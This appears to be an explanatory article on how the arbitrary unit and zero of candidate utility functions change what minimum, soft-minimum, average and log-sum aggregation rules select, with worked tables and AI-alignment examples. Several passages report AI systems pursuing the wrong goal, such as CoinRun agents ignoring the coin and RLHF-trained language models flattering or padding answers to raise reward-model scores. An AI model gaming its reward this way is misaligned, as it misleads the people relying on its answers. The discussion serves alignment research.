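# Normalizing Candidate Utility Functions Before Taking a Minimum or Soft-Minimum

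## Several candidate utility functions and the cautious rule for combining them

Normalizing several utility functions means putting them on a common scale so that their values can be compared. This matters when an agent has to act without knowing which of several utility functions correctly describes its goal. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems face this problem whenever their training data fit more than one goal. A cautious agent can judge each outcome by the lowest score that any of the functions gives it, and then pick the outcome whose lowest score is highest. But the numbers in a utility function are partly a matter of convention, like degrees on a thermometer, so expressing the same goals in different numbers may change which outcome the agent picks.

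### What a utility function fixes

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure which outcome an act will bring about, the act's expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. The basic slogan of expected-utility theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* puts it, is "choose the act with the highest expected utility". The agent does not have to find the utilities by introspection. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet four consistency conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles exactly as the agent does.

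Any agent's preferences can be represented by more than one utility function. Suppose an agent's utilities are 0 for a spoiled holiday, 3 for a weekend at home and 4 for a week by the sea. The agent is then indifferent between the weekend at home and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the sea and a 1/4 chance of the spoiled holiday, because 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 0 = 3. If we double every utility and add 10, the outcomes score 10, 16 and 18. The gamble's expected utility is then 3/4 × 18 + 1/4 × 10 = 16, so the agent is still indifferent. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 9 and 16, which keeps the outcomes in the same order. But the gamble's expected utility is now 12, more than the 9 for the weekend at home, so the squared utilities represent an agent with a greater taste for risk.

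In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does

u′(x) = a · u(x) + b, for any positive a and any b,

since the expected value of u′ is always a times the expected value of u, plus b, and the order of the gambles stays as it was. (A negative a would turn the order upside down.) Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. The factor a amounts to a choice of unit, or scale, and the constant b to a choice of zero, or offset. On the account in the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, the utility function is unique once someone has chosen both.

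A statement about utilities carries information only if it holds in every version of the numbers. One such statement is that the step from the spoiled holiday to the weekend at home is three times as large as the step from there to the sea. The claims that the spoiled holiday scores zero, or that one outcome scores twice as much as another, hold in only some versions. The freedom to choose a version is harmless for an agent with a single utility function, because every version recommends the same acts. It matters when someone compares two functions to see which gives the higher number.

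### Where the candidates come from

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect numerical reward, and a reward function expresses the designer's goal. The total reward over a course of events serves as a utility function. The designer usually conveys the goal through examples, which cover only some of the situations the system could face.

AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong gives an example in AXRP's interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. An AI learns from videos of happy people, which earn it a high reward, and perhaps from videos of sad people, which earn it less. "Make humans happy" fits these data, but "make videos of happy humans" fits them better, since the reward literally depended on videos. A powerful system that adopted the second goal would fill the universe with footage. Armstrong hopes that a system with a decent model of the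 world would also come up with the first goal. He ranks that goal below the video goal in simplicity and fit, but far above the idea that the reward had been tracking stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He calls this a strong belief and says that he has not proved it.

The number of candidates is not obvious either. Armstrong's example is a set of images in which one handwritten digit sits above another, either two zeros labelled "zero" or two ones labelled "one". A person sees two features that could explain the label, the upper digit and the lower one. But there are hundreds, since nearly every curve of every digit is enough to tell the classes apart, and it takes new data, in which some of these features no longer occur together, to show which distinctions matter. The list of candidates therefore depends on what the system has seen and on what people find worth distinguishing. This matters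 for the cautious rule because each added candidate can only lower an outcome's worst score or leave it unchanged.

The same ambiguity has turned up in a real experiment. CoinRun is a platform video game in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles and earns its only reward by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still played competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand side had earned the same reward in training, and the agents had learned to do the second, which was apparently easier. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) had the same result. Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement when just 2% of the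 training levels had randomly placed coins, but a designer would have to notice the ambiguity first to know to move the coin.

Those agents each learned one way of behaving and never held two candidates at once. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, built one that did. Their proprietary algorithm let the agent explore 50 of the altered levels without any reward, compared what it met there with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right and one for getting the coin. They then counted how often various agents got the coin on 50,000 further levels:

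- A crude policy of always moving right, with random jumps, hit the coin by accident 55.50% of the time.
- The ordinary trained agent managed 59.13%, which probably reflects its skill at staying alive and little else.
- A "prudent" agent that maximized the average of the two candidates reached 65.42%.
- An agent that showed a human one picture for each candidate, and learned from the answer which was right, reached 71.70%.

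Keeping both candidates thus helped even without further information, though asking helped more. This result comes from a single game in which the combining rule was an average. The game was also an easy case for any combining rule, because the paper defines both rewards as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so they already share a zero and a unit. Utility functions for happy humans and for videos of happy humans share neither, and no obvious number of videos equals one happy life.

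### Three ways of combining them

A weighted average multiplies each candidate's score for an outcome by a weight, usually the probability that the candidate is correct, and adds the results. The agent then picks the outcome with the highest total. This extends expected-utility theory from uncertainty about the world to uncertainty about the goal.

Minimum aggregation scores each outcome by the lowest value any candidate gives it and picks the outcome with the highest score. It ignores how probable each candidate on the list is. Decision theorists have long studied such rules, and *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (2022) presents one of them, maximin utility, as a hedge against the worst case for an agent unsure of its own utility function.

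When acts have uncertain results, the agent can take the minimum before or after averaging over possible outcomes. Suppose one outcome scores 10 on the first candidate and 0 on the second, and another scores 0 and 10. Each has a minimum of 0, so an agent that takes the minimum first values a coin toss between them at 0. But the toss has an expected score of 5 on each candidate, so an agent that takes expectations first values it at 5. Maximin utility in the form just mentioned takes expectations first. The two orders agree when outcomes are certain.

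A soft-minimum is a smooth function that stays close to the lowest score but gives the other candidates some weight. An adjustable setting determines how close it stays. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive one version, with a logarithmic formula, from an imagined adversary who shifts probability towards the low scores but is penalized for departing from the agent's actual beliefs. If the penalty is large enough to prevent any shift, the result is the plain average. If there is no penalty, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst score and the result is the minimum. Penalties in between give intermediate results, so the choice between an average and a minimum is a matter of degree.

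A soft minimum also suits gradient-based learning better than a strict minimum, which has a kink wherever two candidates tie for lowest. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) includes a soft minimum among its objectives for agents with several reward functions, and outlines a way to train agents on any continuous, differentiable objective.

### Why guard against the worst candidate

The usual motive is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks something well tends to stop doing so once people or machines optimize for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with school tests. Test results reflect understanding fairly well when nobody cares much about them, but students under pressure to get good grades learn for the test or cheat, so their marks rise without their understanding improving.

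AI developers run into this when they train language models on human feedback. They first fit a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. Hahami and colleagues list flattery and padded answers among the results, since both can raise the predicted score without improving the answer. One remedy they analyse is to train several reward models and trust an answer less where the models disagree.

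Optimizing a wrong goal harder makes the outcome worse. Langosco and colleagues point out that an incompetent agent causes only accidents, while an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, show that this doesn't require malice by comparing it to people who cut down a rainforest and destroy the animals' home without having anything against them.

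An average over candidates gives some protection here, since an outcome that is dreadful on one candidate loses points for it. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues that this protection is weak, because an average will still accept something terrible for one candidate in exchange for moderate gains on many others. Its rough calculation is that the right candidate needs a weight above one half before an average is guaranteed to give it any consideration. For example, if every candidate's scores run from 0 to 1 and the right one has a weight of 0.4, driving it from its best score to its worst lowers the average by 0.4, while the others together could raise it by as much as 0.6. The discussion under the essay gives a simpler example, with half the probability on a goal of making paperclips and half on making staples. Nothing in the average pushes the agent to make some of each, so if a combined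 paperclip-and-staple is inefficient, the agent will gamble on one and ignore the other.

A minimum blocks such trades outright. Once a candidate has the lowest score, no gain elsewhere makes up for lowering it further.

People disagree about how often the trades would be ruinous. One reply to the essay holds that the calculation applies only if the right utility function is roughly linear in resources. If that function drops steeply when something essential is missing, maximizing the average will avoid the loss, provided that the candidates include that steep drop. Armstrong goes further in *bayesianism versus conservatism versus goodhart*, where he defines both rules and argues that a carefully built average is the better form of caution. A commenter on that post gives the best argument for the minimum, using the example of a driver choosing a route where an opponent has hidden landmines.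 The driver should plan for the most damaging layout because the opponent will have chosen it. Most uncertainty about goals involves no opponent, but strong optimization can have a similar effect because it selects outcomes that a faulty utility function overrates.

Neither rule helps if the right function is missing from the list. Armstrong, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, notes that if all the candidates concern economic output and human survival, no way of combining them will give any weight to happiness.

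### Comparing units and comparing levels

The two rules depend on different features of the candidates' numbers. Suppose an agent averages two candidates H and V with weights p and q, so that an outcome x scores p · H(x) + q · V(x). Adding a constant c to all of H's numbers raises every outcome's average by p · c, so the agent's choice doesn't change. The location of each candidate's zero therefore doesn't matter, but its units do, because multiplying H's numbers by ten has the same effect on the choice as multiplying its weight by ten. An agent that averages only needs to know how the size of a unit on H compares with a unit on V.

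Taking the minimum of H(x) and V(x) means comparing their levels at each outcome x, which is meaningful only if the two functions share a zero as well as a unit. Adding a large enough constant to H, for example, makes V the lower of the two at every outcome, so the minimum depends on V alone.

A similar problem arises even when there is a single, known goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must cope with many maze layouts, and considers training them on whichever layout is worst for them. If "worst" means the lowest score, this can fail when some layouts offer little reward whatever the agent does, because such a layout sets the minimum and the agent has no reason to do better elsewhere. The paper obtains a guarantee by instead using regret, the shortfall from the best score achievable in each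 layout. A candidate utility function whose values are low throughout can dominate a minimum in the same way.

The ordinary notion of harm also requires a reference level. Marklund and colleagues observe that a result can fall short of the best possible and still be an improvement, so distance from the optimum cannot show whether an agent has done harm. Their reference level is the value people would have had without the agent.

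In an invented example, the candidate utility functions are H, "make humans happy", and V, "make videos of happy humans". In outcome A, the system puts nearly everything into video production. In outcome C, people flourish and hardly anyone films them. Outcome B lies between the two.

| Outcome | H (happy humans) | V (videos) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 1 |

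Minimum aggregation picks B because its lowest score is 6, compared with 2 for A and 1 for C. B's 6 under H and 6 under V come from scales that have not yet been made comparable, so B may not be the sensible compromise between happiness and videos that it appears to be.

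## How a change of unit or zero changes the choice

With minimum aggregation, the agent picks B from the raw scores of H and V. Suppose the designer had counted video in a smaller unit, making every V score ten times as large, or had set the zero of H 8 points lower. Either change alone would make the agent pick a different option, even though neither affects the preferences that H and V represent.

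| Version | A (H, V) | B (H, V) | C (H, V) | Lowest scores | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 9 | 6, 6 | 10, 1 | 2, 6, 1 | B |
| V × 10 | 2, 90 | 6, 60 | 10, 10 | 2, 6, 10 | C |
| H + 8 | 10, 9 | 14, 6 | 18, 1 | 9, 6, 1 | A |

Multiplying V by 10 raises C's score on V from 1 to 10, equal to its score on H, so C now has the highest minimum. Adding 8 to H puts H above V at every outcome. The minimum then always equals V, so the agent picks A, which scores highest on V.

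B still wins if V is multiplied by any factor between 1/3 and 6, or if any constant between −5 and 4 is added to H. These margins are not reassuring, because nothing about H or V makes one unit or zero more correct than another. Switching V between videos, minutes of footage and single frames can change its unit by far more than a factor of 6.

The version with H + 8 is also more dangerous. Because V is lowest everywhere, the agent would give up any amount of human happiness, down to V's level, for the smallest gain in video. Armstrong's *bayesianism versus conservatism versus goodhart* describes this behaviour in an agent that maximizes the minimum. If an essential quantity has already fallen below zero, the agent will sacrifice nearly all of some other good, however much of it there was, for a tiny chance of bringing the first quantity back up. Something really has gone wrong in that example,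 but a badly placed zero makes the agent behave the same way when nothing has gone wrong.

### Any Pareto-optimal outcome can win

The running example is typical. Take any list of candidates u₁, …, uₙ and any Pareto-optimal outcome x. Subtract from each candidate its own score for x:

vᵢ(y) = uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x).

Now x scores 0 on every candidate, so its minimum is 0. If another outcome y also has a minimum of 0 or more, then uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every i. Since x is Pareto-optimal, y can't be better on any candidate, so the two have identical scores. Every outcome that scores differently from x on any candidate therefore has a negative minimum, and x wins.

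For example, subtracting 10 from H and 1 from V makes C win. H then gives −8, −4 and 0 to the three outcomes and V gives 8, 5 and 0, so the minimums are −8, −4 and 0.

Once the zeros are in this position, the units stop mattering. Multiplying each vᵢ by any positive factor leaves x at 0 and every rival's minimum below it. *A novel multiobjective evolutionary algorithm based on decomposition and multi-reference points strategy* (2021) states a theorem to this effect from multi-objective optimization, the search for solutions that balance several measures at once. The theorem applies to a method that Pascoletti and Serafini introduced in 1984, which scores solutions by their distance from a reference point along a chosen direction. The direction plays the same role as the units. If the reference point has the same values as a Pareto-optimal solution, that solution is optimal for every allowed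 direction. Varying the reference point alone is enough to reach every Pareto-optimal solution.

Changing units can also make x win if every candidate gives x a positive score. Dividing each candidate by its own score for x makes x score 1 on all of them. Any other outcome with a minimum of 1 or more would have to be at least as good as x on every candidate, so x wins by the same argument. For C, we divide H by 10 and V by 1, and the minimums become 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

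The zeros limit which outcomes a change of units can make win. If V's zero were 3 points higher, V would give the outcomes 6, 3 and −2. C would then have a negative minimum in any units and B a positive one, so no change of units could make C win.

Engineers often put the zeros above everything attainable, so that all scores are negative. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method. It measures how far each objective falls short of an ideal value, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and picks the solution whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. This is minimum aggregation with the ideal point as the zero and the weights setting the units. The paper cites a 1983 theorem that a solution is weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative beats it on every objective, if and only if the method picks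 it under some choice of weights.

The "only if" half limits the arbitrariness. If an outcome is worse than some alternative on every candidate, its minimum is lower than that alternative's under any units and zeros, so the rule never selects it. The minimum rules out nothing else by itself. This is an advantage for an engineer with a client, because every other trade-off is available and the client can adjust the weights until the design looks right. An agent that has to choose without a client gets no guidance from the rule beyond avoiding outcomes that all its candidates agree are worse.

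A weakly Pareto-optimal winner may still be worse than another outcome on one utility and no better on any other. Suppose a fourth outcome D scored 6 on H and 7 on V. Its minimum ties with B's, although D is better on V and no worse on H. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) presents Wierzbicki's remedy, which adds a small multiple of the sum of all the scaled deviations to the worst one. With a multiple of 0.01 and the zeros unchanged, B scores 6.12 and D scores 6.13.

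The zeros need not be exact. *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* (2026) reports that, for given weights, a family of reference points leads to the same solution, just as B is chosen here for any constant between −5 and 4. An agent still needs some reason to start in the right region, and finding that reason is the problem of choosing a reference point.

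### What a weighted average ignores

If we choose by weighted average instead, the choice doesn't depend on the zeros, though it still depends on the units. With equal weights, A, B and C average 5.5, 6 and 5.5. Adding 8 to H raises the averages to 9.5, 10 and 9.5, so B is still the highest.

Changing the unit does affect an average, but in the opposite direction from a minimum. Multiplying V by 10 gives averages of 46, 33 and 10, so the agent picks A, the option with the highest V score. The same change made the minimum pick C, the option with the highest H score. Larger numbers give a candidate more influence on an average but less on a minimum over positive scores, because the candidate is seldom the lowest. If an agent maximizes a minimum over positive scores, a designer who multiplies a safety objective by 10 to make the agent take it more seriously will instead reduce its influence.

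An average also can't select every compromise. If B scored only 5 on each candidate, it would still be Pareto-optimal, and the minimum would still pick it. But with weight p on H, A's average is 9 − 7p and C's is 1 + 9p. B's 5 beats A only if p is above 4/7 and beats C only if p is below 4/9, so no weights, and hence no units, can make the average pick B. Lin and colleagues point out that, in general, a weighted sum misses every solution on the parts of the trade-off curve that bend inwards.

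Armstrong thinks a carefully built average can tolerate mistakes about units. The average in *bayesianism versus conservatism versus goodhart* treats some variables as roughly linear goods, some as necessities whose loss wipes out most of the value, and some as potential disasters whose harm grows exponentially. A wrong constant factor then tends to have a small effect compared with the penalties for losing a necessity or causing a disaster. But those penalties apply when a variable "goes negative", so the designer must know where its zero lies. Shifting a candidate's zero doesn't change the choice under a plain average, but shifting a variable's zero can change it here, because that moves a threshold inside the candidates.

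### The soft-minimum and its sharpness

A soft-minimum needs a weight pᵢ for each candidate, usually the probability that it is the right one, and a positive number b, its sharpness:

S(x) = −(1/b) · log Σᵢ pᵢ · exp(−b · uᵢ(x)).

The weights add up to 1 and the logarithm is natural. The exponential is larger for lower scores, so they contribute most to the sum, and the logarithm converts the sum back into units of utility. With equal weights and b = 1, the running example gives 2.69 for A, 6 for B and 1.69 for C, close to the hard minimums of 2, 6 and 1.

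To see how close S stays in general, let m be the lowest score that x receives and pₖ the weight of the candidate that gives it. Taking exp(−b · m) out of the sum leaves

S(x) = m − (1/b) · log Σᵢ pᵢ · exp(−b · (uᵢ(x) − m)).

The remaining sum is at most 1, since none of its exponents is positive, and at least pₖ, since candidate k alone contributes that much. So S(x) lies between m and m + (1/b) · log(1/pₖ). As b grows, S(x) approaches the hard minimum m. For n equally weighted candidates, S(x) exceeds m by at most (log n)/b, which agrees with the error bound Lin and colleagues give for their smoothed rule.

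When b is small, exp(−b · u) is approximately 1 − b · u + b² · u²/2, and S is approximately the weighted average of the scores minus b/2 times their variance. A mild soft-minimum is therefore roughly an average with a penalty for disagreement, and as b approaches 0 only the average is left. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses the formula to choose among a language model's possible answers, gives the same approximation. At b = 0.1, for example, A's average of 5.5 and variance of 12.25 give an estimate of 4.89, and the exact value is 4.90.

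Now add a constant cᵢ to candidate i. Its term in the sum becomes

pᵢ · exp(−b · (uᵢ(x) + cᵢ)) = [pᵢ · exp(−b · cᵢ)] · exp(−b · uᵢ(x)),

which is what the sum would contain if the candidate had kept its old numbers and its weight had changed by a factor of exp(−b · cᵢ). (The new weights no longer add up to 1, but rescaling them shifts S by the same amount for every outcome.) Moving a zero is therefore equivalent to changing a probability. With b = 1, adding 8 to H has the same effect as dividing its weight by exp(8), or about 3,000. An agent that considers H and V equally likely then behaves as if it were nearly certain of V, and picks A.

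The effect of evidence for or against a candidate also depends on b. Multiplying a candidate's weight by one millionth is the same as raising all its scores by 13.8/b. If b = 1, a candidate with one millionth of a rival's weight has to score an outcome 13.8 points lower than the rival does to have the same effect. If b = 10, a difference of 1.4 points is enough. The hard minimum ignores probabilities, so no difference is needed.

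The selection result also holds for the soft-minimum. If every candidate has its zero at a Pareto-optimal outcome x, then S(x) = 0. Every other outcome scores below zero on some candidate, which makes its S negative if the soft-minimum is sharp enough. With a finite list of outcomes, some value of b is sharp enough to do this for all of them, so x has the highest S. Since zeros and weights are interchangeable, adjusting the probabilities and leaving the zeros alone could give the same result.

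Changing a candidate's unit changes its sharpness. If aᵢ multiplies its scores, its term becomes pᵢ · exp(−(b · aᵢ) · uᵢ(x)), so its sharpness is b · aᵢ instead of b. With V × 10 and b = 1, the soft-minimum gives 2.69, 6.69 and 10, so it picks C, as the hard minimum did. But the effect of a higher sharpness depends on the candidate's zero. A large multiplier raises positive scores until they have little effect on the soft-minimum, and lowers negative scores until they almost entirely determine it. If V's zero were at 5, V would give 4, 1 and −4, and multiplying by 10 would change C's score from −4 to −40 instead of from 1 to 10.

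What happens if the same factor a multiplies every candidate? The hard minimum is simply a times as large, so the choice stays the same. For the soft-minimum,

−(1/b) · log Σᵢ pᵢ · exp(−b · a · uᵢ(x)) = a · [−(1/(a·b)) · log Σᵢ pᵢ · exp(−(a·b) · uᵢ(x))].

The expression in square brackets is a soft-minimum of the original scores with sharpness a · b, so expressing all the candidates in smaller units makes the agent more cautious. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.8 to V and 0.2 to H, and uses b = 0.1. The soft-minimum is 7.15 for A, 6 for B and 2.26 for C, so the agent chooses A. If both candidates' scores are ten times as large and b is still 0.1, the values are 36.1, 60 and 12.2, and the agent chooses B. A value of b is therefore meaningful only together with the unit of the scores, and copying it to another system can change how cautious the agent is.

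Zou and colleagues note a related property, that adding one constant to all the scores adds the same constant to S. They find this useful because training often leaves a learned reward model's zero and unit undetermined. The property applies only when all the scores shift by the same amount. If several reward models each have their own arbitrary zero, the differences between their shifts act as changes of weight. Scaling all the scores by the same factor changes the sharpness. Zou and colleagues therefore normalize each model's scores for every prompt before applying the formula in the version of their method that combines several models.

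### The soft-minimum as an average of bent utilities

S(x) rises whenever Σᵢ pᵢ · (−exp(−b · uᵢ(x))) rises, so maximizing one maximizes the other. When outcomes are certain, a soft-minimum therefore ranks them the same way as a weighted average of the candidates, after each candidate has passed through a curve that exaggerates losses and flattens gains. Economists describe this curve as having constant absolute risk aversion.

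Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested this kind of function on agents with several objectives. One of their functions turns each objective's score x into 1 − exp(−c · x) and adds the results. This sum ranks outcomes the same way as an equally weighted soft-minimum with b = c. Their general method first multiplies each objective by its own scaling factor. They left every factor at 1 in their experiments but suggested that a human could set them or the agent could learn them.

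This partly supports Armstrong's claim that any good argument for a minimum, or for a smooth version of it, can be used to build a better weighted average. But −exp(−b · u) is not a positive affine transformation of u, so it represents a different attitude to gambles, as squaring the holiday utilities did. The agent averages more risk-averse versions of its candidates, and how risk-averse they are depends on b and on the arbitrary units.

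### An adversary who pays to shift the weights

The adversary that Hahami and colleagues imagined makes these results easier to picture. To lower an outcome's score, the adversary replaces the agent's weights p with new weights q. The price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ · log(qᵢ/pᵢ), which is 0 when the two sets of weights are the same and grows as they move apart. The soft-minimum is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

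S(x) = the minimum over q of [ Σᵢ qᵢ · uᵢ(x) + (1/b) · KL(q‖p) ].

The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives the general formula and connects it to robust control, the design of controllers that still work when the model of the system is wrong. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) derives the formula for agents whose environment may not behave as expected.

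The proof is short. Let Z = Σᵢ pᵢ · exp(−b · uᵢ(x)), and define a particular set of weights by q*ᵢ = pᵢ · exp(−b · uᵢ(x))/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives b · uᵢ(x) = log(pᵢ/q*ᵢ) − log Z. Substituting this into the expression in square brackets turns it into

(1/b) · KL(q‖q*) − (1/b) · log Z.

Only the KL term depends on q. It is never negative and is 0 when q = q*, so the minimum is −(1/b) · log Z, which is S(x).

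In the running example with equal weights, outcome A scores 2 on H and 9 on V. At b = 1, the adversary puts 99.9% of the weight on H and incurs a penalty of about 0.69, for a total of 2.69. At b = 0.1, the penalty for the same shift would be ten times as large, so the adversary raises H's weight only from one half to two thirds. This lowers the weighted average to 4.32 and adds a penalty of 0.58, for a total of 4.90.

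The adversary's penalty for each unit of KL divergence is 1/b units of utility. Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies the damage the adversary can do by 10 but leaves this penalty the same, so the adversary shifts more weight. Adding a positive constant to H gives the adversary less reason to put weight on H, as lowering H's probability would.

### The sum of logarithms

Armstrong has suggested another conservative mix for the happiness and video goals, log(R₁) + log(R₂), or log(H) + log(V) in the running example. He expects an agent that maximizes it to make many videos of happy humans, but also many happy humans. A sum of logarithms is largest where the product of the rewards is largest. The products for A, B and C are 18, 36 and 10, so the agent picks B.

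Changing a utility function's unit doesn't change the choice under this rule. Since log(10 · V) = log 10 + log V, multiplying V by 10 adds the same constant to every outcome's score. The products become 180, 360 and 100, and the agent still picks B. Changing the zero can change the choice, because log(H + 8) isn't log H plus a constant. With H + 8, the products are 90, 84 and 18, and the agent picks A.

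The choice of zeros matters as much here as it does for the minimum. The logarithm is defined only for positive numbers, so an outcome that scores zero or less on any candidate is excluded. If H's zero moves to 9 and V's stays where it is, C is the only outcome with two positive scores. In general, if the list of outcomes is finite, placing each candidate's zero just below its score for a Pareto-optimal outcome x excludes every other outcome.

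The position of the zero also affects how cautious the rule is. When a candidate's utility is just above its zero, a small loss on that candidate lowers the score sharply, much as it does under a minimum. Far above the zero, the logarithm is almost linear. When c is large, log(H + c) is approximately log c + H/c, so if the designer adds a large c to H and a large d to V, the agent in effect maximizes H/c + V/d, a weighted average whose weights depend on the distances to the two zeros.

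Modifying the logarithm to accept negative scores makes the choice depend on units. Another of Smith and colleagues' functions uses log(1 + x) for positive scores and 1 − exp(−x) for the rest, which join smoothly at zero. On the running example it picks B. If V is divided by 10, it picks C, while the plain sum of logarithms still picks B. The added 1 is fixed, so the result depends on how large V's values are relative to it.

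### Taking the minimum before or after averaging over chance

The coin toss between two lopsided outcomes showed that a minimum can give different results before and after averaging over chance. The same is true of the soft-minimum, the sum of logarithms and other nonlinear rules. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, applying the rule to average scores gives the "scalarised expected returns", and averaging the rule's results gives the "expected scalarised returns". *AETDICE* (2026) gives an example with a sum of logarithms and three actions. Mixing two of the actions equally gives log 25 if the agent averages first, but log 9 if it takes logarithms first. The third action gives log 16 either way. Rewards of 1 and 9, 9 and 1, and 4 and 4 would produce these figures. So an agent that averages first randomizes between the two lopsided actions, while one that takes logarithms first chooses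 the third.

For a minimum, averaging first never gives a lower value than taking the minimum first, because each candidate's average is at least the average of the minimums. The difference can change the agent's choice. Suppose again that B scores 5 on both candidates, and the agent can choose a gamble with a 9/16 chance of A and a 7/16 chance of C. The gamble's expected score is 5.5 on both H and V, so an agent that averages first prefers it to B. An agent that takes the minimum first values the gamble at 9/16 × 2 + 7/16 × 1, or about 1.56, and picks B.

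*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends averaging before applying the rule when the user cares about utility over time. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends applying the rule first when the user's utility comes from a single run.

Uncertainty about the goal gives a separate reason to average first. Only one of H and V is correct, and which one it is doesn't depend on how the gamble turns out. The gamble is worth 5.5 under either one, but an agent that takes the minimum first values it at 1.56 because it judges A by H and C by V, as if the true goal changed with the outcome. Averaging first also has a drawback, because the agent may regret its gamble. If the gamble lands on C, whose minimum is 1, the agent will prefer B and switch to it if it still can.

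The selection proof works for policies as well as outcomes when the agent averages each candidate over outcomes before taking the minimum. Expectation is linear, so subtracting a constant from a candidate has the same effect before and after averaging. Any Pareto-optimal policy, including a randomized one, therefore gets the highest score under some choice of zeros. An agent that takes the minimum first gives each outcome a single number and averages these numbers, so a gamble never scores higher than its best possible outcome. No choice of zeros can make this agent strictly prefer a gamble between A and C to both A and C.

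Randomized policies also make the choice change less abruptly. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, apply a soft-minimum to expected returns, with each objective's zero at or above its best attainable value and the weights as units. They prove that each set of weights leads to exactly one Pareto-optimal combination of returns, and that every such combination results from some set of weights. They also prove that the combination changes smoothly with the weights as long as none of them comes too close to zero. A small error in the units then causes a correspondingly small error in the result, while an agent limited to A, B and C jumps from B to C when the factor on V passes 6. The guarantee assumes that the zeros are already set. When Kubo and colleagues train neural networks, the best attainable values are generally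 unknown, so they have to estimate them from data.

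## Fixing the zero with a reference point

One way to align the zeros is to choose a single outcome or policy r as a reference point and subtract each candidate's value at r. Outcome x's score under candidate i is then uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(r). Any constant added to uᵢ appears in both terms and cancels. The scores measure gains and losses from r, and the designer has to justify one reference point instead of a separate constant for each candidate.

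### A robot that doubts its reward function

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) met this problem while building a cautious planner. They imagine an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a mobile robot. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her function rewards reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that takes it literally may drive into lava.

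Their robot treats Alice's function as evidence about what she wanted. It assumes she tends to write functions that lead to good behaviour on the training map. A function that penalizes lava and one that rewards it lead to the same behaviour on a map without lava, so both remain plausible. The robot samples plausible functions as its candidates and chooses the route with the highest worst-case utility across them.

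Each candidate is a list of weights on terrain features, and a route's reward is the weighted sum of its features. Adding a constant to one feature everywhere therefore shifts each candidate's scores by that constant times its weight on the feature. Because the weights differ, the candidates' zeros move relative to one another, which can change a worst-case planner's choice.

The paper's appendix illustrates the problem with two actions. Subtracting the second action's features from both makes the second action score 0 on every candidate. The robot then picks it unless the first action scores above 0 on all of them, which happens only if every candidate in the sample ranks the first action higher. The appendix calls this behaviour clearly undesirable, since the zero of a feature is usually arbitrary. It explains that "rewards are not absolute, they are relative", so a worst-case planner needs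 something to compare them with.

The evidence about Alice doesn't determine the candidates' zeros either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting the training features by a constant leaves every candidate's probability unchanged, because the shift multiplies the top and bottom of the probability formula by the same factor. The robot could therefore learn a lot about the candidates and still not know how to line up their zeros.

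In the running example, each option wins when it serves as the reference point:

| Reference point | A (H, V) | B (H, V) | C (H, V) | Lowest scores | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 4, −3 | 8, −8 | 0, −3, −8 | A |
| B | −4, 3 | 0, 0 | 4, −5 | −4, 0, −5 | B |
| C | −8, 8 | −4, 5 | 0, 0 | −8, −4, 0 | C |

The selection result for Pareto-optimal outcomes applies here too, but the designer doesn't have to search for unusual constants. Describing outcomes relative to the current plan leads the procedure to select that plan, even if the designer didn't intend it.

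A reference point outside the option set can be more informative. Suppose that if the system were switched off, people would be at 2 on H and there would be no videos, so V would be 0. The gains are then 0, 4 and 8 on H and 9, 6 and 1 on V, and B has the highest minimum, 4. If people would instead be at 7 on H without the system, the gains on H are −5, −1 and 3. Both A and B now leave people worse off than having no system, and C wins. With a hard minimum, the winner depends only on the reference point's V score minus its H score. B wins if the difference is between −5 and 4, A wins if it is higher, and C wins if it is lower. Bargaining theorists similarly measure each party's gains from the disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail.

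What would happen without the system is a factual question, so using the answer to set the zero is better than picking an arbitrary constant. But "without the system" could reasonably mean the world just before the system started, a world where nobody built it, or a world where a competitor did.

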